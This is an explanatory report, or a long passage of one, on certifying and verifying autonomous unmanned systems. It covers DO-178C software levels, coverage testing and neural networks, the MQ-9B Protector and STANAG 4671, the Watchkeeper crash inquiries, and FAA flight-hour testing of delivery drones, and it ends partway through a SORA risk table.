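# Certifying and Verifying Autonomous Unmanned Systems Beyond Existing Standards

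## How a conventional machine is certified, and what autonomy changes

An unmanned system is a vehicle that flies, floats or drives with no person aboard, together with its control station and the data links that connect them. An authority normally has to approve the system before it can operate among people. Most of the approval rules date from a time when engineers could write down beforehand everything a machine would do. This is still possible for many unmanned systems, but less so for those whose software works out what to do next.

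Autonomy is a system's ability to choose its own actions in pursuit of a task without step-by-step human control. A drone that a pilot steers from the ground is unmanned but has little autonomy. Autonomy also differs from automation. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) classes an assembly-plant robot as automated, even though it may work all day without help, because the factory controls everything the robot will meet and engineers can therefore predict every movement. An autonomous system works in surroundings that nobody controls to that degree.

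Autonomy is distinct from artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of carrying out the task. A driverless truck might recognise obstacles with a learned component (one whose behaviour comes from training on data) and plan its route with rules that programmers wrote. It could also be autonomous with no learned component. The distinction matters for approval because a learned component is hard to inspect, whereas a system of readable rules can still act unpredictably in the real world.

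Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that those requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real task. Certification is a formal finding by an authority that the system meets the requirements set for its use. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Regulations bind the manufacturer, while standards, usually written by panels of experts, give guidance on how to prove compliance. For a particular aircraft, the authority sets a certification basis, which is the list of requirements it will judge the aircraft against, and accepts certain methods of showing that the aircraft meets them, known as means of compliance.

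### From a hazard to a software level

This process is most developed for passenger aircraft. It begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or misbehaved. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has them sort these outcomes by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, pairs each severity class with a target rate. The last column below adds the matching software level.

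| Severity class | Typical effect | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
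| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target | E |

The figure of one in a billion is derived from the historical accident rate. Older European guidance, JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*, put that rate at roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. The usual target for all of an aircraft's systems together is ten times stricter, at one accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the rest of the calculation, which assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition. Because the 100 is a round assumption, the target is best read as a convention that has served well. The FAA also requires that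 no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, regardless of its calculated probability.

Rates like these make sense for a pump or a relay, which wears out at a pace engineers can measure. A programming mistake, however, is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the wrong combination of inputs arrives. Engineers used to look for such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, and for simple equipment they still can. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. It allows manufacturers to use development assurance instead, which bases confidence on the rigour of the process that produced the software.

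The main standard for that process is DO-178C, which, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), is the primary document that the American, European and Canadian authorities use to approve software in commercial aircraft. It assigns software a level from A to E based on how severe a failure the software could cause, with A the most severe. Software at a more severe level must satisfy more objectives, and someone independent of the developer must check more of them. Nobody can calculate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from a level A certificate, because the levels do not correspond to measured failure rates. The approach rests on the judgement that very careful work leaves very few dangerous mistakes.

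### Requirements, tests and coverage

Under DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They then link requirements, code and tests so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, count 43 objectives for verification alone, only a limited subset of which applies at level D.

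*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes two steps for deciding whether software has been tested enough. Reviewers first check that the tests cover every requirement adequately. They then run those tests and record which parts of the code executed, which is called structural coverage. If some part never ran, either a requirement is missing or the program contains behaviour that nobody specified.

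The strictness of the measure depends on the level. Level C requires statement coverage, so every statement must run at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which also requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

A drone rule such as "return home if the battery is low AND no task is active" has two conditions, so MC/DC needs three tests.

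| Test | Battery low? | No task active? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Return home |
| 2 | No | Yes | Carry on |
| 3 | Yes | No | Carry on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the battery, and the result changes, so the battery condition matters by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the task condition. The fourth combination, with both answers "no", isn't needed for MC/DC. If the programmer typed OR where the requirement had AND, two tests could complete decision coverage, one with both answers "yes" and one with both "no", and the faulty program would pass both. Tests 2 and 3 would each expose the mistake. The reduction in tests grows with the size of the rule. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as eleven tests.

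The example also shows a limit of verification. A drone that follows this rule perfectly will ignore a low battery for as long as it has a task, and may crash. It will still pass every test, because the software meets the requirement. Only validation would catch the problem, because it checks whether the required behavior is desirable.

Coverage is informative here because the code's behaviour depends on its branches, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights, which a training algorithm sets automatically. A very small network might compute a steering command as 0.8 × (left sensor) − 0.3 × (right sensor). Any input executes that line, so one test gives full coverage. If 0.8 were changed to −0.8, the vehicle would respond the opposite way to its left sensor, but coverage would still be 100%. Real networks repeat this kind of arithmetic with thousands or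 millions of weights.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the network's neurons, its individual computing units. They also built a tool that searches for inputs on which similar networks disagree. In a test using only images, it found a driving network that correctly steered left on one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image. A code coverage report would not show any difference between the two images.

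The links between requirements and code also break down in a trained network, because nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet the existing standard in the least demanding cases by treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D, which covers only software whose failure would have a minor effect. The broken links therefore do not block approval at that level, provided that the network stops learning before it enters service. They remain a problem for more critical functions, which European regulators are trying to address with learning assurance, an extension of development assurance to data and training.

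### What the operator used to do

Conventional certification also relies on the crew. When an analysis shows that a failure is safe only if the pilots respond to it, the FAA has the manufacturer check that they will notice the warning and can act in time. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume in the analysis that the pilots respond correctly. The severity classes also depend partly on how much harder a failure makes the crew's job. A remote pilot can fill some of this role while the data link works, but an autonomous system may have nobody whose response the manufacturer can count on in the analysis.

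The Department of Defense draws the consequence in its 2025 guidebook. When a system takes physical action without human control, a great deal of responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators spend years learning to recognise and avoid the risks of the equipment they use. Take them away, and that knowledge has to be in the design before the first mission. Operators also repair bad instructions. People who plan missions leave many assumptions unstated because they can count on a human to fill them in, and a competent pilot would bring the drone with the low battery home whatever its rule said. Without the pilot, a designer must foresee the case and a tester must think to try it. (This is a claim about who has to do the safety work. Who answers for an accident is a separate question, which the department describes as uncertain.)

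Four problems follow from this shift, and existing standards leave each of them at least partly open.

Nobody can list in advance everything an autonomous system should do. The department estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, teammates and threats facing such a system could easily number in the billions to trillions, and writing requirements for all of them is no easier than testing them. Its guidebook describes engineers trying to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they write "the arm shall not contact objects", they have forbidden the arm to grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the list will miss some. They can also end up prescribing every movement, which leaves nothing for the autonomy to do, or deleting the requirement as untestable. More generally, Leahy and colleagues point out that people expect a human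 to act reasonably, but "reasonable" is very hard to turn into requirements.

One partial remedy is to restrict the system to an operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, weather, traffic and task in which it is meant to work. The system, or someone monitoring it, then has to detect when it has left those conditions.

One way to test whether a machine is safe enough is to run it and count the accidents. For a target of less than one accident per million hours, Leahy and colleagues object that gathering the data would mean putting unverified systems into service for a long time. If accidents occur at random at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the target is met takes about three million hours without an accident, or some 340 years for one vehicle running day and night. A substantial software change during that time would cast doubt on the hours already collected.

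The FAA's safety analysis accounts for gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, which separate security standards cover. The separation makes sense because the probability calculations used for accidental faults don't work for attacks. If two independent faults each have a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in a given hour, the chance of both occurring in that hour is one in 10 billion. That figure no longer applies if an attacker can cause both at once. Autonomous systems give attackers more opportunities. The Department of Defense points out that an adversary can jam or falsify their data links, and can deceive learned components with small changes to their inputs, with no operator present who might notice something odd.

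The department distinguishes trustworthiness, which is how far a system deserves reliance, from trust, which is how far a person is willing to rely on it. Testers can measure trustworthiness, at least in part, as a property of the machine, while trust varies with a person's training, experience and temperament. People may stop checking a system that still needs checking, or refuse to use one that works, and a certificate does not guarantee that they will rely on it appropriately. Testing also has to include the people, because the same system may need a human to approve its decisions at one moment, supervise at another, and do nothing at a third. The handovers between these arrangements need their own tests, including some in which the person who should step in does not.

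**Who decides that the evidence is enough.** For an airliner, manufacturers and authorities broadly agree on how much evidence is enough, based on severity classes and software levels. Autonomy weakens that agreement, because even extensive test results may be a poor guide to how the system will behave in the next situation. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) adds that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context, so a change in surroundings or threat can reopen a settled decision. A named authority has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safety measures. The Department of Defense gives an example in which commanders want an autonomous system for an upcoming operation. The system is untested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but sending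 it now could save lives. The department asks, without answering, whether anyone can ethically use it.

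## The MQ-9B and the standards behind its certificate

The MQ-9B is a large propeller-driven drone made by the American company General Atomics. The Royal Air Force flies a version called Protector RG Mk1, which a crew controls from the ground. On 29 April 2025 the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates British military flying, granted Protector a Military Type Certificate. According to General Atomics' *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025), no maker of large drones had previously earned such a certificate through rigorous compliance with STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness standard for unmanned aircraft.

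The company started with a working aircraft, the MQ-9A, in January 2014 and redesigned it to meet the standard. Its chief executive, Linden Blue, put the investment at more than $500 million over 11 years. That sum covered both development and certification, so certification alone cost less.

The certificate allows Protector to fly without geographic restrictions, including over densely populated areas. Sprenger (2025), in *General Atomics touts UK breakthrough in drone airspace integration*, explains that military drones must normally stay in protected corridors over land because their designers traditionally gave little thought to engines that fail safely or to avoiding mid-air collisions.

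Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5810 Issue 8*, the British rule for these certificates, a certificate shows that the type design meets the appropriate airworthiness requirements. The type design is the set of drawings, specifications and limits that every aircraft of the type shares. The certificate therefore covers only the aircraft's design, and its crew, maintainers and missions need other approvals.

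### What General Atomics had to show

The certification basis centred on STANAG 4671 Edition 2, from 2017. To meet it, General Atomics added lightning protection, fire protection and anti-icing equipment, which it says other large drones lack. The company flew three test aircraft. It loaded a full-size airframe to its ultimate loads, normally one and a half times the greatest loads expected in service, and tested for bird strikes and hail. It also put an airframe through 120,000 simulated flight hours, three times its intended life, to look for fatigue. The engineers documented this work in more than 140,000 pages of technical data.

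The company followed DO-178C, the process standard that airliner manufacturers use, for the flight-critical software, and the companion standard, DO-254, for the electronics. It kept the mission software strictly separate from the software that flies the aircraft, which lets engineers change how the drone uses its cameras or radar without re-examining the evidence on flight control. The separation also means that the most demanding evidence covers the part of the system whose behaviour is easiest to specify in advance.

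These figures come from the manufacturer, which has an interest in making the achievement sound large, but most of the work they describe is familiar. Engineers have tested wings for decades, and a wing bends in much the same way with or without a pilot aboard.

### What STANAG 4671 covers

NATO's *STANAG 4671* applies to fixed-wing military drones with a take-off weight between 150 and 20,000 kg that will regularly share airspace with other traffic. It is based on CS-23, the European code for small aeroplanes, and seven of its nine subparts cover subjects carried over from that code, such as structure, engines and equipment. The other two are new and cover the data link and the control station, which crewed aircraft don't need. If one NATO country certifies a drone against the standard, other countries that have ratified the standard should be able to approve the drone more quickly.

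The central safety requirement, paragraph 1309, covers the whole system, including the ground equipment. It needs its own definition of a catastrophic failure because an aircraft with no one aboard can crash without killing anyone. In the first edition, a failure is catastrophic if it could lead to uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash, either of which could kill someone. The probability scale is looser than the one for airliners. "Extremely remote" means between one failure per 100,000 flight hours and one per million, whereas the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes uses the same term for one per 10 million or less.

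The standard excludes sixteen areas, including avoiding other aircraft, training the crew, protecting the data link from deliberate interference, and releasing weapons. The most important exclusion for autonomy is "non-deterministic flight", in which the flight path is not set beforehand or the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do.

The glossary defines "autonomous" as carrying out predefined processes that the crew need not start or supervise directly. A drone that loses its data link and flies a stored route to a stored landing site is autonomous in that sense, and STANAG 4671 can cover it. A drone that chooses its own way around an unexpected storm falls under the exclusion if its crew cannot predict the choice. The first edition contained this exclusion, and the current text, NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), repeats it. The current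 text also leaves out cybersecurity, although NATO acknowledges that cybersecurity issues may bring their own safety risks.

None of this bans unpredictable drones, because NATO expects national authorities to approve the excluded areas in other ways and to add requirements where needed. In its guidance *Certified Category UAS*, Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, accepts the third edition of STANAG 4671 only with supplements, on subjects that include cybersecurity, navigation and human factors. DASA had not yet prescribed any design requirements for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, so an applicant who needs such a system has to propose the requirements. DASA also observed that, as of about 2021, designers and authorities had made little use of the standard, so it lacked a proven safety record. For a sufficiently novel design, DASA might conclude that STANAG 4671 is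 not an adequate basis for certification at all.

Protector's weapons are an example of an excluded area that an authority can handle separately. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Completes Qualification Testing for UK Protector Weapons* (2026), the company finished qualifying the Paveway IV bomb and the Brimstone 3 missile on 18 June 2026, nearly 14 months after the type certificate. Weapons on an uncrewed aircraft raise questions that largely don't arise on a crewed one. For example, DASA asks designers to consider whether a weapon will return to a safe state if the data link fails, and whether a corrupted message could arm it.

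### Messages, hazards and levels of autonomy

Airworthiness standards are only one family of standards relevant to unmanned systems. STANAG 4586 and the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) cover interoperability, the ability of equipment from different makers to work together. MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety. Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) is a framework for describing autonomy, developed by a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

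| Standard | What it specifies | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4671 | Design and construction of fixed-wing military drones | Unpredictable flight, collision avoidance, cybersecurity |
| STANAG 4586 | Interfaces and messages between control stations and unmanned aircraft | Whether the action in a message is a good one |
| JAUS | Messages among the parts of an unmanned system on land, at sea or in the air | Whether the action in a message is a good one |
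| MIL-STD-882E | A method for finding, rating and accepting hazards | What evidence would be enough for a learned component |
| ALFUS | Terms and scales for describing how autonomous a system is | Whether a system at a given level is safe |

STANAG 4586 lets one country's control station work with another country's drone. It defines five levels of interoperability, from receiving a drone's sensor data indirectly, through controlling its sensors, to controlling the aircraft, including launch and recovery. JAUS, which began with US military ground robots, defines messages for tasks such as reporting a position or setting a speed. A driverless truck and its planning software can both comply with JAUS, and the truck might still drive into a crowd. This could happen if the software sends the truck to a point on the far side of the crowd, even if the message has the right format, arrives on time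 and names a valid location.

MIL-STD-882E comes closer to addressing the problem. Engineers list the hazards, rate each by severity and probability, reduce the risks and have an official accept what remains, with more senior officials accepting larger risks. Software has no useful failure rate, so they classify it by how much control it has and how severe the possible accident is. If a driverless truck's steering software could kill someone, and no person or device could reliably intervene in time, the software belongs in the most critical class. The developer must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.

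This at least directs the most work to the software with the most freedom. But the prescribed work assumes an analyst can learn how the software behaves by reading it, which is not true of a neural network.

ALFUS rates a system on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment, and its independence from people. Separate ratings are useful because a single number can mislead. A robot that patrols an empty, fenced field for a week is very independent of people but has an easy environment, while a remotely driven robot in a collapsed building depends heavily on people but has a difficult one. The scales help buyers specify what they want, but they contain no accident rate or pass mark, so two vehicles with identical scores could differ greatly in safety.

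### The gaps that standards bodies list

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates standard-setting in the United States, has tracked gaps in drone standards against a roadmap from June 2020. ANSI's *Gaps Progress Report* (2025), published in November, is the last update to that roadmap. It compiles contributions and staff research, and ANSI cautions against reading it as a consensus.

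ANSI gives its highest priority, "most critical", to software approval (gap A10) and cybersecurity (gap A12). It groups automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence in one entry (gap A19) and ranks it one tier lower, as "critical". ANSI last updated the software entry in April 2025 and the other two in November 2025. All three were still listed more than five years after the roadmap was published.

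The entry on design and construction (gap A1) helps explain why they persist. Many standards for crewed aircraft could scale to drones, but ANSI finds that they don't address the features that unmanned safety depends on, such as software, the control link, the control station and detecting other aircraft. The entry still has a "green" status because standards bodies have published or started numerous documents. In ANSI's scheme, green means that work is moving forward, so a green gap may still be wide open.

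Few developers may have reached the point of certification. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, surveyed people who build autonomous systems in fields from cars to spacecraft. Of the 41 who answered a question about certification, about ten (24%) said that their system had been certified. The sample is small, and a system without a certificate may never have needed one. The researchers also collected the answers between April and June 2019, several years before the first guidelines written for autonomous systems, so the survey is best treated as a baseline. They are now repeating it.

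### Watchkeeper

Compliance is valuable only if it prevents accidents, and Protector is too new to provide much evidence of whether it does. When Protector received its certificate, Janes (2025) expected it to enter service later that year. The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone weighing up to 500 kg, has a longer record. The Ministry of Defence gave the French company Thales the contract in 2005 and expected a first operational capability by June 2010. The army did not begin flying it until 2014, partly because of software certification requirements.

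Watchkeeper's crew send commands to an onboard computer, which has full authority over the flying controls and carries them out. Engineers set the behaviour of this highly automated aircraft in advance, which should make it a favourable case for conventional certification. Yet Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* reported that five aircraft out of a fleet of 54 had been wrecked.

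| Aircraft | Date | Place | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WK031 | 16 October 2014 | West Wales Airport | Problems with the Master Override |
| WK006 | 2 November 2015 | Boscombe Down | Master Override again, with too little detailed information about it |
| WK042 | 3 February 2017 | Cardigan Bay | Moisture blocked both airspeed sensors |
| WK043 | 24 March 2017 | Cardigan Bay | The backup computer was in standby when the main one failed |
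| WK050 | 13 June 2018 | Near Aberporth | Landed beyond its touchdown point and hit a tree |

The Master Override is a crew command that switches off some of the automatic protections. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) and the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) cover those first two losses. The two losses in early 2017 are more useful for judging compliance, because the investigators also examined how far the operator followed the rules.

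WK042 was on a trial of its de-icing system. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) found that the aircraft was within every environmental limit in its flight permit. It had flown less than 33 hours of a 6,000-hour life and had no outstanding faults. The rain never exceeded 5 mm an hour, and the permit's caution against flight began at 8 mm. Both pitot tubes, which face forward and measure the pressure of the oncoming air, were working at the start and had their heaters on, but moisture probably blocked both after long periods in cloud and rain.

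The computer calculates airspeed from the difference between the pressure in the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. If water traps the pressure in the tube, a climb into thinner air increases the difference, and the computed speed rises even though the real speed has not. With a completely blocked tube, an aircraft flying steadily at 70 knots would appear to be flying at about 84 knots after climbing just 30 metres. The natural response to excess speed is to raise the nose or reduce power, and either one brings the aircraft closer to a stall.

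WK042 began to pitch up and down in growing swings. The software's protective manoeuvres were correct for the speeds it was receiving, but those speeds were wrong. The aircraft eventually stalled and spun into the sea from about 2,500 feet.

The computer had logic for rejecting a faulty airspeed sensor, but its designers had meant it for the failure of one sensor, and the same weather disabled both. The Defence Safety Authority also found that Thales's design organisation in the UK did not fully understand how that logic worked. Data from earlier flights with airspeed warnings could have exposed the problem, but the analysis was incomplete. Watchkeeper could also estimate airspeed without the tubes, but the designers had not connected this estimate as a backup.

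The flight control software was rated Safety Integrity Level 3, the second-highest of four levels, and assessors were checking the upgraded version against Level B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. More rigorous coding would probably not have saved the aircraft, because the mistake was in the designers' assumptions about rain, and checking those is part of validation.

Seven weeks later, WK043 crashed on a training flight. Watchkeeper's computer has two sides, A and B, and each can fly the aircraft. Side B is supposed to shadow Side A and take over if Side A fails. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) concluded that a fuse or capacitor in Side A had probably failed. Control passed to Side B, but Side B had been in standby mode since before take-off.

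Side B was in standby because it had never received the command to switch to flight mode. Commands arrive over two data links, and neither was communicating with Side B. The monitoring system could detect that Side B was running, but not which mode it was in. The preflight test had displayed a fault code for each link. Staff believed the combination was acceptable, and WK043 had flown at least 11 times in the previous six weeks with both codes. A maintenance procedure for the codes had existed since August 2013, but nobody used it that day, and some staff were surprised to learn of it.

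Leaving the backup computer in standby removes most of the benefit of having two. If each side fails once in 10,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. With Side B unavailable, a failure of Side A alone leaves no working computer, and that would happen once in 10,000 hours. A safety analysis on paper would still show the rate as once in 100 million.

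The maintainers were partly to blame for WK043 because they did not follow their own procedure. But the Defence Safety Authority also criticised the official safety assessment for concentrating on the integrity of individual units, especially their software, and neglecting the interactions between units, which could be flawed even when each unit met its own standard.

The authority's director general, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, saw common themes across the losses. Neither Thales nor the Ministry of Defence fully understood how Watchkeeper worked, and both had made too little use of simulation and flight data. Watchkeeper was also needlessly complicated to operate. Its crews had 265 pages of quick-reference cards, against 80 for the army's Wildcat helicopter, and so many warnings that they were distracting. The investigators had little evidence, because most of the wreckage stayed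 in the sea and Watchkeeper had no flight recorder built to survive a crash and be found afterwards. ANSI gives flight recorders for drones only medium priority, and last updated that entry in May 2022.

Both 2017 crashes were at sea, which limited the harm, and WK043's crew had directed it towards an emergency point over water when the warnings began. Protector's certificate allows flight over cities, so safety depends more on the aircraft's design. Its certification basis is stronger where Watchkeeper's assessment was weakest, because paragraph 1309 of STANAG 4671 requires a safety analysis of the whole system. This analysis should reveal a backup computer in the wrong mode, provided the analysts know the mode exists.

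### The regulator's answer

The MAA rejects the concern that a regulator with standards like these will block anything new. In *Drone Regulations*, an April 2026 article giving the authority's perspective, Dransfield writes that the MAA moved away from copying the rules for crewed aircraft more than a decade ago. Unmanned aircraft have nobody aboard who can be hurt, so the MAA's requirements increase with the risk to everyone else, from hand-launched quadcopters up to high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft.

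In October 2026 Commodore Neil Mathieson, the MAA's head of regulation and certification, told a conference in London that the authority had so far found a "route to yes" for every unmanned system it had met, and he invited industry to keep challenging it (Allison, 2026, *We have always found a route to yes, says air regulator*). Whether a system needs full certification depends on its size, speed, complexity and purpose, and any system that carries people needs it. Of roughly 180 unmanned systems in the British inventory, only Protector is certified.

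That proportion makes the claim more believable but less impressive. The authority has approved most systems without the kind of evidence General Atomics had to produce, generally because they are small enough not to need it. The record also omits any company that considered the 11 years and $500 million involved and decided not to apply.

An audience member raised the harder case of an autonomous aircraft carrying 400 kg, and asked how anyone could guarantee that the latches would hold the load unless the developer had engineered the software to a standard such as DO-178C. Mathieson agreed, and said that large drones sharing airspace with airliners would potentially have to reach the same level as crewed aircraft. He said the armed forces were not currently asking for such aircraft because everyone was concentrating on smaller systems. DO-178C could support the latch software. If the aircraft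 also chose its own route in ways its crew could not predict, that behaviour would fall outside STANAG 4671, and the MAA has not yet certified an aircraft of that kind.

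## Delivery drones approved by flight record and operating risk

Most small drones never go through anything like Protector's certification. A 13 kg delivery drone could hardly justify the effort, and it would do much less damage in a crash. Civil authorities rely instead on evidence of how the whole aircraft performs over many hours of flying and how many people it would endanger where it operates. Neither kind of evidence requires anyone to read the drone's software, which makes the approach attractive for autonomous systems, although regulators adopted it because the aircraft were small.

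### Flight testing the Matternet M2

The American company Matternet applied to the FAA in May 2018 for a type certificate for its M2, a battery-powered drone meant to carry medical materials. The FAA's proposal in the Federal Register (2020) describes an aircraft weighing up to 29 pounds (13 kg) that cruises at up to 45 mph, stays below 400 feet and flies out of its pilot's sight. One pilot could be responsible for as many as 20 of these drones.

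The FAA had no airworthiness standards for a delivery drone like Matternet's M2, but its regulations allow it to write criteria for a single unusual design. In September 2022, after a four-year evaluation, Matternet (2022) announced the M2's type certificate as the first for a non-military unmanned aircraft in the United States. According to O'Connor's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*, the M2 flew commercially under an exemption during the evaluation, and Matternet had begun paid deliveries with the parcel company UPS in 2019.

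The FAA calls its method durability and reliability (D&R) testing. Makers of crewed aircraft usually show compliance one component at a time, by inspection, analysis or test. For a drone this small and simple, the FAA decided that test flights of the complete aircraft and a short list of design requirements would achieve the same safety objective. The requirements cover matters that test flights alone might not address, such as lightning, cybersecurity and what the drone does when it loses its data link.

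The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* lists ten designs that received final criteria in early 2022, including the M2 and Amazon's MK27-2, an 89-pound delivery drone. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the MK27-2 explain the reasoning behind the tests.

The company first describes the intended operation, including the weather, the surroundings and the number of drones per pilot. This description is much like an operational design domain, because it determines the tests and the limits in the flight manual. The drone must then fly across its full range of speeds, weights, winds and distances, including the worst combinations, while each pilot handles the maximum number of aircraft. The company must use pilots of average skill and ground equipment that only just meets its specification, and may not do any extra maintenance.

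The drone passes only if it completes all of this without a serious failure. Serious failures include losing control, leaving the permitted area, hitting an obstacle, and making an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. In separate tests, engineers cause faults that are likely in service, such as a dead motor, a lost data link or a missing GPS signal. The drone must stay under control and inside its permitted area each time.

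In its most important decision for autonomy, the FAA declined to require either a structured development process for critical software, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had suggested, or DO-178C, which two members of the public wanted. The company must test any software that could affect safety, track every version and record defects, but the FAA doesn't directly evaluate how the company wrote the code. The FAA also refused a request from the airline pilots' union, ALPA, for a system safety analysis like the one for airliners, saying that testing would show whether the design was reliable.

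Approval based on flight testing avoids the problem of tracing a neural network's weights to requirements, because a flight test works the same way whatever produced the behaviour. The drawback is that nobody looks for faults that the test flights don't trigger. Watchkeeper's airspeed logic had such a fault, which did no harm until the same rain blocked both sensors.

### What a clean record proves

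The published criteria do not set a required number of flight hours. The FAA agrees on the method with each applicant, and has said only that a drone delivering packages in a city needs more hours than the same drone working over farmland. Simple statistics show how strongly a given number of hours supports a claim of reliability.

If a drone fails at random, at a constant average rate of *r* failures per hour, the chance that it flies *n* hours without a failure is e^(−*rn*). If the true rate were 3/*n*, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. After *n* hours without a failure, a tester can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/*n*. The last column below assumes a test fleet of 20 drones that each fly eight hours a day.

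| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 hours | 150 | About 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | About 19 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | About 5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | About 51,000 years |

Within a month, a company can collect the evidence for a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours, but it could never collect enough for the airliner target this way.

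Statistically, a company need not discard its flight record after a failure during testing. With one failure, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 4,700 hours in total, instead of 3,000, to support the same claim of one in 1,000. An industry group, the Small UAV Coalition, asked the FAA to let a company keep its earlier hours if it had found and fixed the cause of a failure. The FAA answered that the tests were meant to show reliability through a successful accumulation of flight hours, and that it did not intend to make analysis a required part of the process. There is also good statistical reason to be wary of the coalition's idea, because a fix changes the drone, so the earlier hours were flown on a slightly different machine.

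But restarting the count after a failure can also make a drone look more reliable than it is. A drone that fails on average once every 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a failure. If the company restarted after each failure without improving anything, it would have a better than even chance of a failure-free run within 14 attempts. The FAA partly guards against this by requiring the company to report all of an individual drone's flights once that drone begins the tests.

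The calculation also assumes that the drone stays the same. Suppose the test fleet above went into service and received new software every 30 days. Each version would fly about 4,800 hours, so even after ten years of flying, a perfect record for any one version would only rule out failure rates above one in 1,600 hours. The company could carry earlier hours forward if it could show that an update had no effect on safety, but showing this takes the kind of software knowledge that flight testing was supposed to make unnecessary. EASA warned the FAA that approval based on many flight hours would limit later changes to the drone. The FAA replied that the usual rules for design changes apply, and that it was still developing procedures for drones approved this way.

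A new environment weakens the record just as much. A drone that can't detect thin cables could make four deliveries an hour for 3,000 hours without an accident in a suburb where all the cables are underground. If the company then expanded to a suburb where one garden in 200 has a cable across the drone's path, the same drone would hit a cable about once every 50 hours.

### SORA, Manna and Carbonix

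Many authorities outside the United States start by assessing the operation rather than the aircraft. They use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities.

The applicant works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people underneath. A parachute or similar measure can reduce the class. The applicant also assigns an air risk class, from *a* to *d*, based on the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI.

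| Final ground risk class | Air risk *a* | Air risk *b* | Air risk *c* | Air risk *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

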